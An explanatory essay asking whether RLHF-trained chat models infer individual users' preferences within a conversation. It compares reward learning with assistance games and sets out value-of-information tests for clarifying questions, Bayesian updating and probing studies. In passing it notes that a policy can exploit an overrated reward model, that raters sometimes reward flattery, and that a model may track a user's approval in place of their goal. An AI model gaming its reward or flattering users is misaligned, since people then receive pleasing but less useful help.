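# Do Chat Models Trained by Reward Learning Infer Users' Preferences in Context?

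## Reward learning and assistance as two ways to build a helpful system

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. When someone opens a new conversation, the model usually has little information about who they are or what they want. A request to explain inflation may come from a schoolchild or an economist, and someone who asks for a shorter letter may want one line cut or half the text.

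Researchers have described two ways of building a system that helps people whose wishes it does not know in advance. In *separated reward learning*, developers first learn what people want and then train a system to achieve it. Most chat models are trained this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An *assistance agent* learns what the person wants while it is helping them. It starts out uncertain about the person's goal, narrows it down as it acts, and asks a question when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking. It is less clear how much a model trained by RLHF differs from an assistance agent during a conversation, even though the two designs differ in principle. The answer depends on details of both designs.

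### How RLHF trains a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions, about Germany and Italy.

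In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, using a method that later work builds on. They hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses. People in this role are called *raters*. Their judgements train the model, though they are often not its users.

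The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good responses that raters had written to about 13,000 prompts. This already produces a usable *policy*, the rule that turns the conversation so far into a next response. In a language model, the rule consists of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the method extracts many pairwise judgements from each sitting. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

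$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

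$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy does not chase the score alone. It maximises

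$$E\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from which it started. The subtracted term grows as the two drift apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint tends to find responses that it overrates. InstructGPT's final version also mixed in some pretraining, to limit losses on standard language benchmarks.

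The method worked well, judged by raters' preferences, which it was designed to satisfy. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters to that same GPT-3 model.

Whether such a model learns about its user depends partly on whose wishes the reward model captures and which prompts raters judge. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to try to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, but acknowledged that raters could get this wrong. Raters also agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. When a prompt doesn't indicate whether its writer wants brevity or detail, and raters disagree, a single score can only reflect the group's overall tendency. Raters could also skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which probably removed some of the cases where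 a clarifying question would have been the best response.

The other feature is the length of an episode, the unit over which reinforcement learning counts reward. In InstructGPT, an episode was one prompt and one response. A policy trained this way never receives the user's reply during training. If it responds with a question, the reward model scores that question, and any better answer the question might have led to doesn't count toward the reward.

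### What pipelines of 2025 and 2026 add

The leading laboratories do not publish their full training recipes, but open recipes show how much has changed. Tülu 3, which Lambert helped to develop at the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million fine-tuning examples, mostly synthetic, and about a million preference pairs. A short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. DeepSeek made that kind of reinforcement learning the main stage of R1's training and used preference-based reward models only for final refinement. By 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one.

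In AI feedback, a language model takes over some of the judging from people, comparing or scoring responses, sometimes against a rubric written for the particular prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is an early example of AI feedback. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This makes it harder to separate learning what people want from training a policy to provide it, but the comparisons still determine what counts as a good response before any user talks to the model.

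Most of these additions change who judges the responses or how many judgements are available, but not how training treats the user's goal. Checkable rewards leave the least room for that goal, since the correct answer to an equation is the same for everyone. Longer episodes are an exception. Lambert describes the usual RLHF episode as a single response, but notes that developers can treat a conversation of several turns as one episode. If reward arrives only at the end of such a conversation, asking a question early can increase it, because the model can use the user's answer in later responses.

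### The assistance game

The rival design starts from a mathematical model called an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant share one reward that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a general definition of such a game. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for inferring what someone is trying to achieve by watching them act. The paper pointed out that watching is often a poor way to learn. A robot learns little from watching a person make coffee efficiently. It would learn more if the person explained the steps, showed it where the spare supplies are, and let it ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

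The definition has the parts below. The right-hand column gives a natural reading for a conversation, although the original examples concern robots.

| Part of the game | Symbol | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | $s \in S$ | The text so far, plus any documents or code under discussion |
| The human's actions | $a^H \in A^H$ | The user's messages and edits |
| The assistant's actions | $a^R \in A^R$ | Answers, questions, changes to a file |
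| Reward parameter | $\theta \in \Theta$ | What this user wants |
| Shared reward | $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | How well things are going by that user's lights |
| Transition rule | $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | How the text and documents change |
| Starting distribution | $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | Which goals users tend to bring |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | How much less a later benefit counts |

The game starts with a random initial state and a random value of $\theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both observe the state, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, but the assistant's choices can depend only on the states and actions it has observed.

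Those observations carry information about $\theta$, because people with different goals act differently. The assistant can therefore keep a *posterior*, the probability it assigns to each possible goal given the evidence so far. To update the posterior by Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the old probability of each $\theta$ by the chance that a person with that goal would have done what this person just did, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

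Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant can act optimally using only the current state and this posterior. This works because $\theta$ is the human's only private information and both players see everything that happens afterwards. In most games with private information, the same approach would fail because each player must also reason about what the other has seen and believes. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, gives the assistant an action, and gives the human a rule for turning $\theta$ into an action. The coordinator therefore faces a one-player problem in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state. In such problems, two histories that lead to the same visible state and the same posterior give the same probabilities of future outcomes for any later plan of action, so the rest of the history cannot improve the choice.

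In their smallest example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 75, against 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes staples. If it sees one of each, the mean is 1/2 and it makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50, against an expected 45 for 90 of either kind.

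The person has a reason to teach. At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, instead of a mixed batch worth 50. Making one of each gives up 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's batch. In the best joint strategy, the person therefore makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The person's teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, so neither has to be programmed in.

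Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that once a robot can receive no more evidence, its best course is to act as if the mean of its posterior were the truth. The robot in this example moves last, so after seeing two staples it behaves exactly like one that is certain that $\theta$ is 1/6. Uncertainty about the goal changes a robot's behaviour only while it can still learn more about that goal.

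The theory so far assumes ideal players. The optimal pair of strategies requires the human and the assistant to have agreed beforehand on how each would act, which real users have not done. Keeping exact probabilities over every goal a person might have also quickly takes too much computation. Researchers are still working to make the approach practical. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training AI assistants.

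### Two modules or one policy

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and co-authors, argues for the assistance design. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. He described a reward-learning system as having two modules. One estimates what the human wants, and the other acts to maximise expected reward under that estimate, which may be a distribution over possible rewards. An assistance agent has both functions in a single policy, so its plans can take account of what it expects to learn later. Since either kind of system can be uncertain about the goal, Shah attributes the advantage of assistance to combining the two functions.

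Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot does not know whether Alice wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistance agent can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A two-module system cannot form this plan, because one module asks the questions and the other does the baking.

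Integration also affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. A guess is worth a third on average, while an answer from Alice guarantees 1. The *value of information* is how much better the assistant expects to do if it learns something before acting. Here it is two thirds, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to Alice is less than that. A module that only estimates the reward function has no such test. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat, then what colour the house should be if it ever needs painting, and then where the owner would prefer to hide from invading Martians. Every answer would improve the robot's estimate of what the owner wants, but only the first is likely to affect what it does.

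An assistance agent can also learn from what people do, without asking them anything. In another of Shah's kitchen examples, a robot loading the dishwasher notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. The robot helps with the baking session in progress, whereas a reward-learning system could watch one complete session and help with the next.

Shah and co-authors rejected the obvious repair of letting the two modules take turns (ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on) because the modules would still not coordinate. The learning module would choose its questions without information about what the acting module was about to do, and the acting module could not plan around an answer that was still to come.

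Shah explained on TalkRL that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, where all the communication happens first and all the acting afterwards. The system can learn nothing more in the second phase, so it loses nothing by fixing its estimate and optimising it, which fits the result about acting on the mean. Assistance has advantages only when the system can still receive evidence while acting. This is the case in a conversation, since each message from the user may reveal more about what they want.

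The comparison covers only agents that are optimal for one mathematical problem or the other, which limits how far it applies to chat models. Shah said explicitly that the paper set aside how to obtain such agents in practice. Shah also distinguished how developers train a system from how it behaves afterward, and thought that training on human feedback could produce either an agent that acts as the assistance model prescribes or one that acts like the two-module system. The two steps of RLHF therefore do not determine how the resulting policy treats an uncertain goal.

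### Fixed weights and an open conversation

A chat model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but fixed weights do not rule out learning about a user's preferences during a conversation. In the formal model of an assistance game, the assistant's policy is a fixed function that takes the history of states and actions as input and returns the next action. The policy needs no retraining as evidence comes in, because the evidence is part of its input. For example, the pie-baking robot always follows the same rule (make the crust, wait, ask, add the filling that Alice names), but the pie it makes depends on her answer.

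A chat model's policy has the same form. At each turn, it takes in the whole conversation so far and returns a response. A network with fixed weights could in principle infer something like a posterior over the user's goals from that text and choose its responses accordingly. It could also do something much cruder, such as producing whatever the average rater would have liked, with a few adjustments for obvious cues. The same training procedure could produce either policy. There is an argument that reward training should favour the inference, but the formulas above do not guarantee it. Does the policy that RLHF finds infer the preferences of the person it is talking to?

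## What would count as inferring preferences in context

*Preference inference in context* means using the conversation to narrow down what a particular user wants, without changing the model's weights. This description loosely fits a model that switches to simpler words after the user mentions a six-year-old, and strictly fits one that computes exact probabilities for every possible goal. Four conditions, each more demanding than the last, cover the range between these two cases.

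| Condition | What the model does | What would show it absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cue sensitivity | Its responses change with cues about the user's goal | Swapping one cue for another leaves the responses the same |
| 2. Posterior-like updating | Evidence accumulates, counts according to its strength, and can overturn an earlier conclusion | Reordering the same facts changes the result, or a later correction has no effect |
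| 3. Acting on uncertainty | It asks, hedges or keeps options open when doubt about the goal makes that worthwhile | It asks or hedges equally often whatever the doubt, the stakes and the cost |
| 4. Goal tracking | Its responses follow the user's goal | With the goal held fixed, responses shift with who the user is or what would please them |

One example can illustrate all four. A user uploads a report and writes "make this report shorter". Suppose the user wants either a one-page summary (goal A) or tighter wording with nothing cut (goal B). Before any other evidence, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.4.

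### How much a cue should count

To test for cue sensitivity, a researcher keeps the report and the request the same and changes one other sentence. In one version the user says that the board will have two minutes to read the report, and in the other that lawyers will check every clause. Chat models' wording is usually partly random, so the researcher has to compare many responses to each version. If summaries are equally common in both, the model lacks even this first property.

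A very simple program can pass the test. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for ranked keywords. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so when a user said that their father was afraid of everybody, the program replied with a stock question about fathers. It responded to keywords without estimating what the user wanted.

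Posterior-like updating also requires the right amount of change. Suppose that 80% of users with goal A would mention the board's two minutes, or something similar, and 10% of users with goal B would. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.48}{0.52} \approx 0.92$$

The calculation is easier to extend in odds. The user's request starts at 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, and the cue is eight times as likely under A, so the odds rise to 12 to 1. If the user then adds that all the tables must stay, and that remark is six times as likely under B, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the probability of A drops to 0.67. The order of the two remarks makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result either way. (Multiplying like this assumes that the cues are independent once the goal is given. Saying the same thing twice should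 therefore not count double.)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to find these likelihoods. They treat whatever a person does, including giving an instruction, as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. If $r$ is a possible reward function, $\psi(c)$ the behaviour that option $c$ calls for and $\beta$ a measure of how reliably the person chooses well, then the chosen option $c^*$ changes the probability of $r$ as follows:

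$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c} e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}\, P(r)$$

The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have chosen, so the options they passed over matter too. A user who wanted a one-page summary could have typed "summarise this on one page", so the vaguer request is some evidence for goal B.

An assistant should not count its own actions as evidence of what the user wants. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* that a robot that did so could conclude, from not having moved yet, that the person must have a goal they don't need help with. A chat model would make the same mistake if it wrote a summary and then treated the draft itself, rather than the user's reaction to it, as evidence that the user wanted one.

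These features suggest several tests. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, used a task in which a simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model must use earlier choices to recommend a flight. They compared two fine-tuned copies of an open model, Gemma-2 9B. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the flights that users actually preferred. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy. Agreement fell for both when the researchers made three of the user's choices random, as they had expected, since such choices leave even the ideal assistant unsure. Both copies therefore passed the checks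 on order and noise, although one was a much better guide to the user's preferences, so passing these checks rules out gross failures but does not show that a model infers preferences accurately.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often proposed hypotheses that contradicted answers it had already received and became confident too early. Both problems grew worse as the conversation got longer.

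A stricter check uses the fact that a Bayesian cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. In the example, the user mentions the board with probability 0.52, which raises the probability of A to 0.92. If the user doesn't mention it, the probability of A falls to 0.25. The average of these two values, weighted by their likelihood, is the original 0.6. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models' predictions for a related property, the martingale property, and found violations. They concluded that learning in context is not Bayesian. That result rules out exact Bayesian updating in the models they tested, but a model can fail this check and still move in the right direction, give more weight to stronger evidence and reverse itself when the evidence does, which is all the second condition requires.

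### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the right version of the report is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one is worth 0. The model can also ask which version the user wants. Asking subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance, and the model learns the goal from the answer.

| Evidence so far | Probability of A | Value of answering now | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
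| The request alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ask |
| Plus the board's two minutes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Answer |
| Plus "all the tables must stay" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Ask |

If $p$ is the probability of the most likely goal and $c$ is the penalty for asking a question, answering now is worth $p$ and asking is worth $1-c$. Asking is better when the chance of a wrong answer, $1-p$, is greater than $c$, which here means when $p$ is below 0.9.

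The same reasoning works for any number of goals and responses. Let $U(g,r)$ be the value of response $r$ to a user with goal $g$. A question that reveals the goal is worth asking when

$$\sum_g P(g)\max_r U(g,r) \;-\; \max_r \sum_g P(g)\,U(g,r) \;>\; c$$

The first term is what the assistant can expect if it learns the goal and then chooses the best response. The second is the most it can expect if it responds now. The difference is the value of information for a question that removes all doubt about the goal. For a question that removes only some doubt, the first term becomes an average over the possible answers, with the assistant choosing the best response after each. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this to choose among questions. The assistant asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and asks nothing if no question's value exceeds its cost.

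A question has no value if no answer would change the response, as with the household robot's question about invading Martians. The customer-service system in *LAVOIR* (2026) skips such questions. For a returned purchase, it asks about the seller and the problem but not about three details that would not affect which team gets the message. Asking a question also has no value if the model ignores the reply.

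Instead of guessing or asking, the model could send both a summary and a tightened full version, which would satisfy either user but give them more to read. If the extra reading adds a loss of $d$, the expected losses are $1-p$ for guessing, $d$ for sending both and $c$ for asking, and the best choice is the one with the smallest loss. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same payoffs to model how people answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When participants were unsure what a customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask if it was long. In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask a question before carrying out a request. A little uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100 compared with none, but more uncertainty raised it no further. People follow the rule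 loosely, so it would be unreasonable to require a chat model to follow it exactly.

An assistant can also choose an action that leaves several goals within reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system that infers a person's goal in a puzzle with locked doors and coloured gems. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems they might want. Its choice depends on its uncertainty about the person's goal, even though it never asks a question.

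The value of asking also depends on what happens after a mistake. If rejecting the wrong version and getting the right one lowers the payoff by a total of 0.2, answering immediately is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92$, which beats asking even without any further cue. In general, if a wrong first attempt lowers the payoff by $k$, the model should ask when $(1-p)k > c$. A model that rarely asks may therefore be behaving sensibly when mistakes are easy to correct. The informative test is whether it asks more when they become harder to correct.

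*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, REVOIR, that makes these comparisons explicitly. A language model proposes several possible intentions and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to candidate questions, and REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. In tests with a small model and simulated users, REVOIR's best result took fewer than six questions per conversation. A variant that aimed only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine, and its answers were slightly less accurate. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, whereas the other methods tested on that model asked more. REVOIR's behaviour comes from a procedure built around the model, so it does not show that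 a chat model would do the same unaided.

### Goals, identities and approval

A model could update well and ask sensible questions while tracking something other than the user's goal. The user's identity is the easiest thing to confuse with their goal, because it is often evidence of that goal. Suppose 80% of managers who ask for a shorter report want a summary. A model that gives these managers summaries will usually be right, whether it has estimated each user's goal or merely associates managers with summaries.

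Inferring preferences from context and relying on a stereotype should produce different responses when the user doesn't fit the stereotype. If a manager says that nothing may be cut, and that remark is 20 times as likely under goal B, the odds that the manager wants a summary fall from 4:1 to 1:5. A model that still writes the summary is relying on the manager's identity. Researchers can also state the goal clearly and vary the user's job, age or nationality. Those details should then affect the response only where they change how best to achieve the goal.

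Distinguishing the user's goal from the user's approval needs a different comparison. Suppose the user needs a one-page summary for the board but mentions being especially proud of the methods chapter. The best summary for the board may leave that chapter out, while the response most likely to please the user gives it a paragraph. In most conversations a response that serves the goal also pleases the user, so ordinary satisfaction ratings can't separate the two. A test needs an independent record of the goal, such as a statement made before the conversation or a measure of how well the final report did its job. Even then, the test can't separate approval from the goal for users who want reassurance, because for them the two coincide.

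### Instructions, constant hedging and memorised replies

When a user asks for a one-page summary and gets one, the response depends on a cue about the goal, so the model meets the first condition. But a system that follows instructions literally and an assistant with an exact posterior would both do the same, so obeying a complete instruction is weak evidence of inference. Responses to incomplete instructions are more informative. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, a person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem they are heading for, and the system brings both. Across their gem puzzles, 97% of the system's helpful actions were the best available, against 58% to 65% for versions that took the words literally. In a comparable test, a user would mention that a submission site rejects anything over 5,000 words, then some messages later ask for a shorter report. A model that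 cuts the report from 9,000 words to 7,000 would leave it too long to submit.

A model that hedges in every reply may seem to account for uncertainty. Sending both versions is reasonable when the penalty for the extra reading is 0.2, the chance of error is 0.4 and the model can't ask. After the remark about the board, the chance of error is 0.08, so the model should send only the summary. If it still sends both, it is hedging out of habit and fails the third condition. A model that ends every reply by asking whether the user would like something different fails for the same reason.

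A memorised table of cues and replies is harder to detect, because with enough entries it could match an ideal assistant in every conversation it covers. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that near-ideal performance is a weak test of whether human perception is Bayesian, since very different processes can produce it. The paper proposes testing transfer to new combinations of familiar elements. Someone who has learned the elements separately can combine them immediately, while a rote learner has to practise each new combination.

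*Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on people. Participants used scattered splashes to estimate where a coin had landed in a pond, and learned from feedback how accurate each of two throwers was. They then saw a familiar thrower paired with a spread of splashes that they had seen only with the other thrower. On a scale where 0 means no transfer and 1 means the transfer expected of an ideal Bayesian, two groups averaged 0.59 and 0.46, so participants did more than recall learned responses but fell well short of the ideal.

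For a chat model, the equivalent is to combine cues that are each common but rarely occur together. A table with an entry for every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 yes-or-no cues have more than a million combinations. A table with one weight per cue is much smaller, and a system that adds up those weights can generalise to new combinations. If the weights are log likelihood ratios and the cues are independent given the goal, adding them to the starting log odds gives exactly the Bayesian posterior log odds. Such a system still counts as inferring, even though it is simple. A real model may also mix strategies. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models in-context learning as a weighted average of a predictor that memorises its training tasks and one that generalises beyond them.

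### As-if inference and an inferring mechanism

A model behaves *as if* it infers preferences when it responds roughly as an agent would if it kept a posterior over the user's goals. It contains an *inferring mechanism* when something inside it represents the possible goals and their likelihood, changes with the evidence, and helps to determine the response. Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in whether they are intelligent, because they process information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine in Block's example lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The question about preferences doesn't depend on who is right, because all four conditions describe behaviour. A user who gets the right report has little reason to care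 how the model arrived at it. The mechanism matters more for predicting what the model will do in untested situations.

Controlled changes to a conversation can show whether a model behaves as if it infers the user's preferences, and transfer tests can also rule out some simple mechanisms. Showing that the model uses a particular mechanism requires looking inside the network. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a proof that an ideal predictor performs Bayesian inference on specially constructed data does not establish that a language model does so with ordinary prompts.

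Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues trained probes on their two flight-recommending models. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, in this case the model's estimate of the user's preferences. They worked on both models, but better on the one with Bayesian training. The researchers then replaced part of the activations with a pattern associated with a particular preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would have and stayed the same otherwise. The model with Bayesian training was correct 77% of the time. The other was correct 52% of the time, close to chance, so its recommendations apparently depended little on the estimate that the probes had found.

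A further calculation supports this reading. The team applied the ideal assistant's formula to the beliefs recovered from each model to produce new recommendations. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only 2 percentage points for the model with Bayesian training, but by 9 points for the other. The second model therefore held information about users' preferences that its own recommendations did not reflect. Testing only its behaviour would have underestimated what it had learned about its users, and using only a probe would have overestimated how much of that information it used.

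If editing a network's internals doesn't change its output, that is weak evidence that the model has no mechanism for inferring preferences, because the edit may have been too small. Editing a single position in a single layer, for example, did not change the recommendations. They changed only after edits to 33 positions across eight layers, probably because the model spreads the information widely.

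## The argument that reward training should produce this inference

RLHF could produce preference inference without any developer building it in. The argument that it should do so has four premises:

1. Which response a rater favours depends on what the user wants.
2. The conversation contains evidence of what the user wants.
3. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to responses that fit this evidence.
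4. A policy can score well on new conversations only if it uses the evidence too.

If all four hold, a policy with fixed weights will narrow down each user's goal as the conversation goes on, much as an assistance agent would.

Zachary Robertson, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in the essay *The Opportunity and Risks of Learning Human Values In-Context*. A reader objected that contractors rank ChatGPT's responses only during training, so the model would seem to carry the contractors' values into every later conversation. Robertson agreed that this differs from an assistance game but replied that ChatGPT could still learn a user's preferences from the conversation. Robertson's model of training treated the person who ranks the responses as the user, though in practice they are usually different people.

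### Learning to infer what training hides

A network can learn to make Bayesian inferences even if nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how this happens when a network trains on many related tasks and has to infer which one it has been given. In a simple case, a training program picks a coin with a random bias, tosses it several times and has the network predict each toss from the earlier ones. It then picks another coin and starts again. The network is never given the bias, so it can do better than a fixed guess only by using the earlier tosses.

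If every bias is equally likely, the best prediction after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is that the next toss will be heads with probability

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

After three heads and one tail, this is two thirds, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. Coins that favour heads produce three heads and one tail more often than coins that favour tails. Among all the training episodes that begin this way, the next toss is therefore heads two thirds of the time. A network that learns to match these frequencies gives the Bayesian answer, whether or not it calculates a posterior as a separate step. The general formula is

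$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the history, $x_t$ is the next observation and $\theta$ is whatever training hides. Each possible $\theta$ makes its own prediction, and the posterior determines how much that prediction counts. The network does the expensive part of the work during training and can then respond to a new coin without changing its weights. In the argument about chat models, $\theta$ is the user's goal and the history is the conversation.

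Pretraining already has this structure. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". They argue that documents have hidden themes that persist from one sentence to the next, and that a model has to infer the theme to predict the text well. The theme here is nationality, although each name alone could just as well be followed by an occupation.

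Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of text, each further example in a prompt shrinks the relative weight of the wrong themes until the right one dominates. The proof assumes that the language model has fitted its training text perfectly, that the right theme occurred in that text, and that the themes are different enough to tell apart. They also trained small networks on artificial documents and found that the hidden themes were crucial for learning from examples in a prompt.

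This theory covers only pretraining, so it supports the argument about RLHF indirectly. Reward training starts from a network that can already infer hidden features of a text. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise holds that pretraining gives a model the ability to infer a user's intent from a prompt, and that later training gets the model to use that ability helpfully.

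Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because an action can affect what the network learns next. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the network repeatedly chose between two options with unknown rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps, so trying an uncertain option early could increase later rewards. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal Bayesian solution's on every task.

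The team also compared the networks' internal states with those of the ideal agent. When they translated a trained network's states into the ideal agent's, the outputs were still nearly right. The reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the networks stored unnecessary detail. For example, a trained network may represent heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, even though an ideal predictor treats them as the same evidence.

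It is unclear how far results like these extend to language. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer recommended accepting *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* but doubted that problems with exact solutions resemble important ones. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports exact Bayesian inference in transformers, the type of network behind chat models, but again on artificial tasks. It notes that natural language offers no correct posterior to compare a model with.

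Falck and colleagues found the violations in large language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models' predictions stayed stable on average after they generated a few missing data points, but drifted after they generated many. The theory therefore makes rough inference plausible for a chat model, especially in situations that resemble its training, but does not guarantee a correct posterior.

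### Raters who have to guess

The premise that raters' choices depend on the user's goal is most likely to hold when users rate the responses to their own prompts. In the report-shortening example, suppose that many users compare a one-page summary with a tightened version and each picks the one they wanted. Suppose also that 60% of those who send only the request choose the summary, compared with 92% of those who also mention that the board has two minutes.

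Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a fraction $p$ of raters choose the summary, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the summary $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the other response. This difference is 0.41 for the request alone and 2.48 after the remark about the board. It falls to 0.69 if the user then adds that all the tables must stay. These values equal the log posterior odds calculated earlier for the same evidence. A reward model trained on users' own choices would therefore learn both which goal is more likely and how likely it is.

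The result changes if the raters are third parties. They read the same conversations, correctly infer that the user probably wants the summary, and choose it every time, whether that probability is 60% or 92%. The reward model therefore learns which response is the best guess, but not how often that guess is wrong.

Real raters fall between these extremes. InstructGPT's raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, but people disagree for many reasons, including taste and carelessness. A reward model can't distinguish a vote that split because raters were unsure of the user's goal from one that split because they liked different prose. Raters also sometimes reward flattery, which makes their choices a less reliable guide to the goal.

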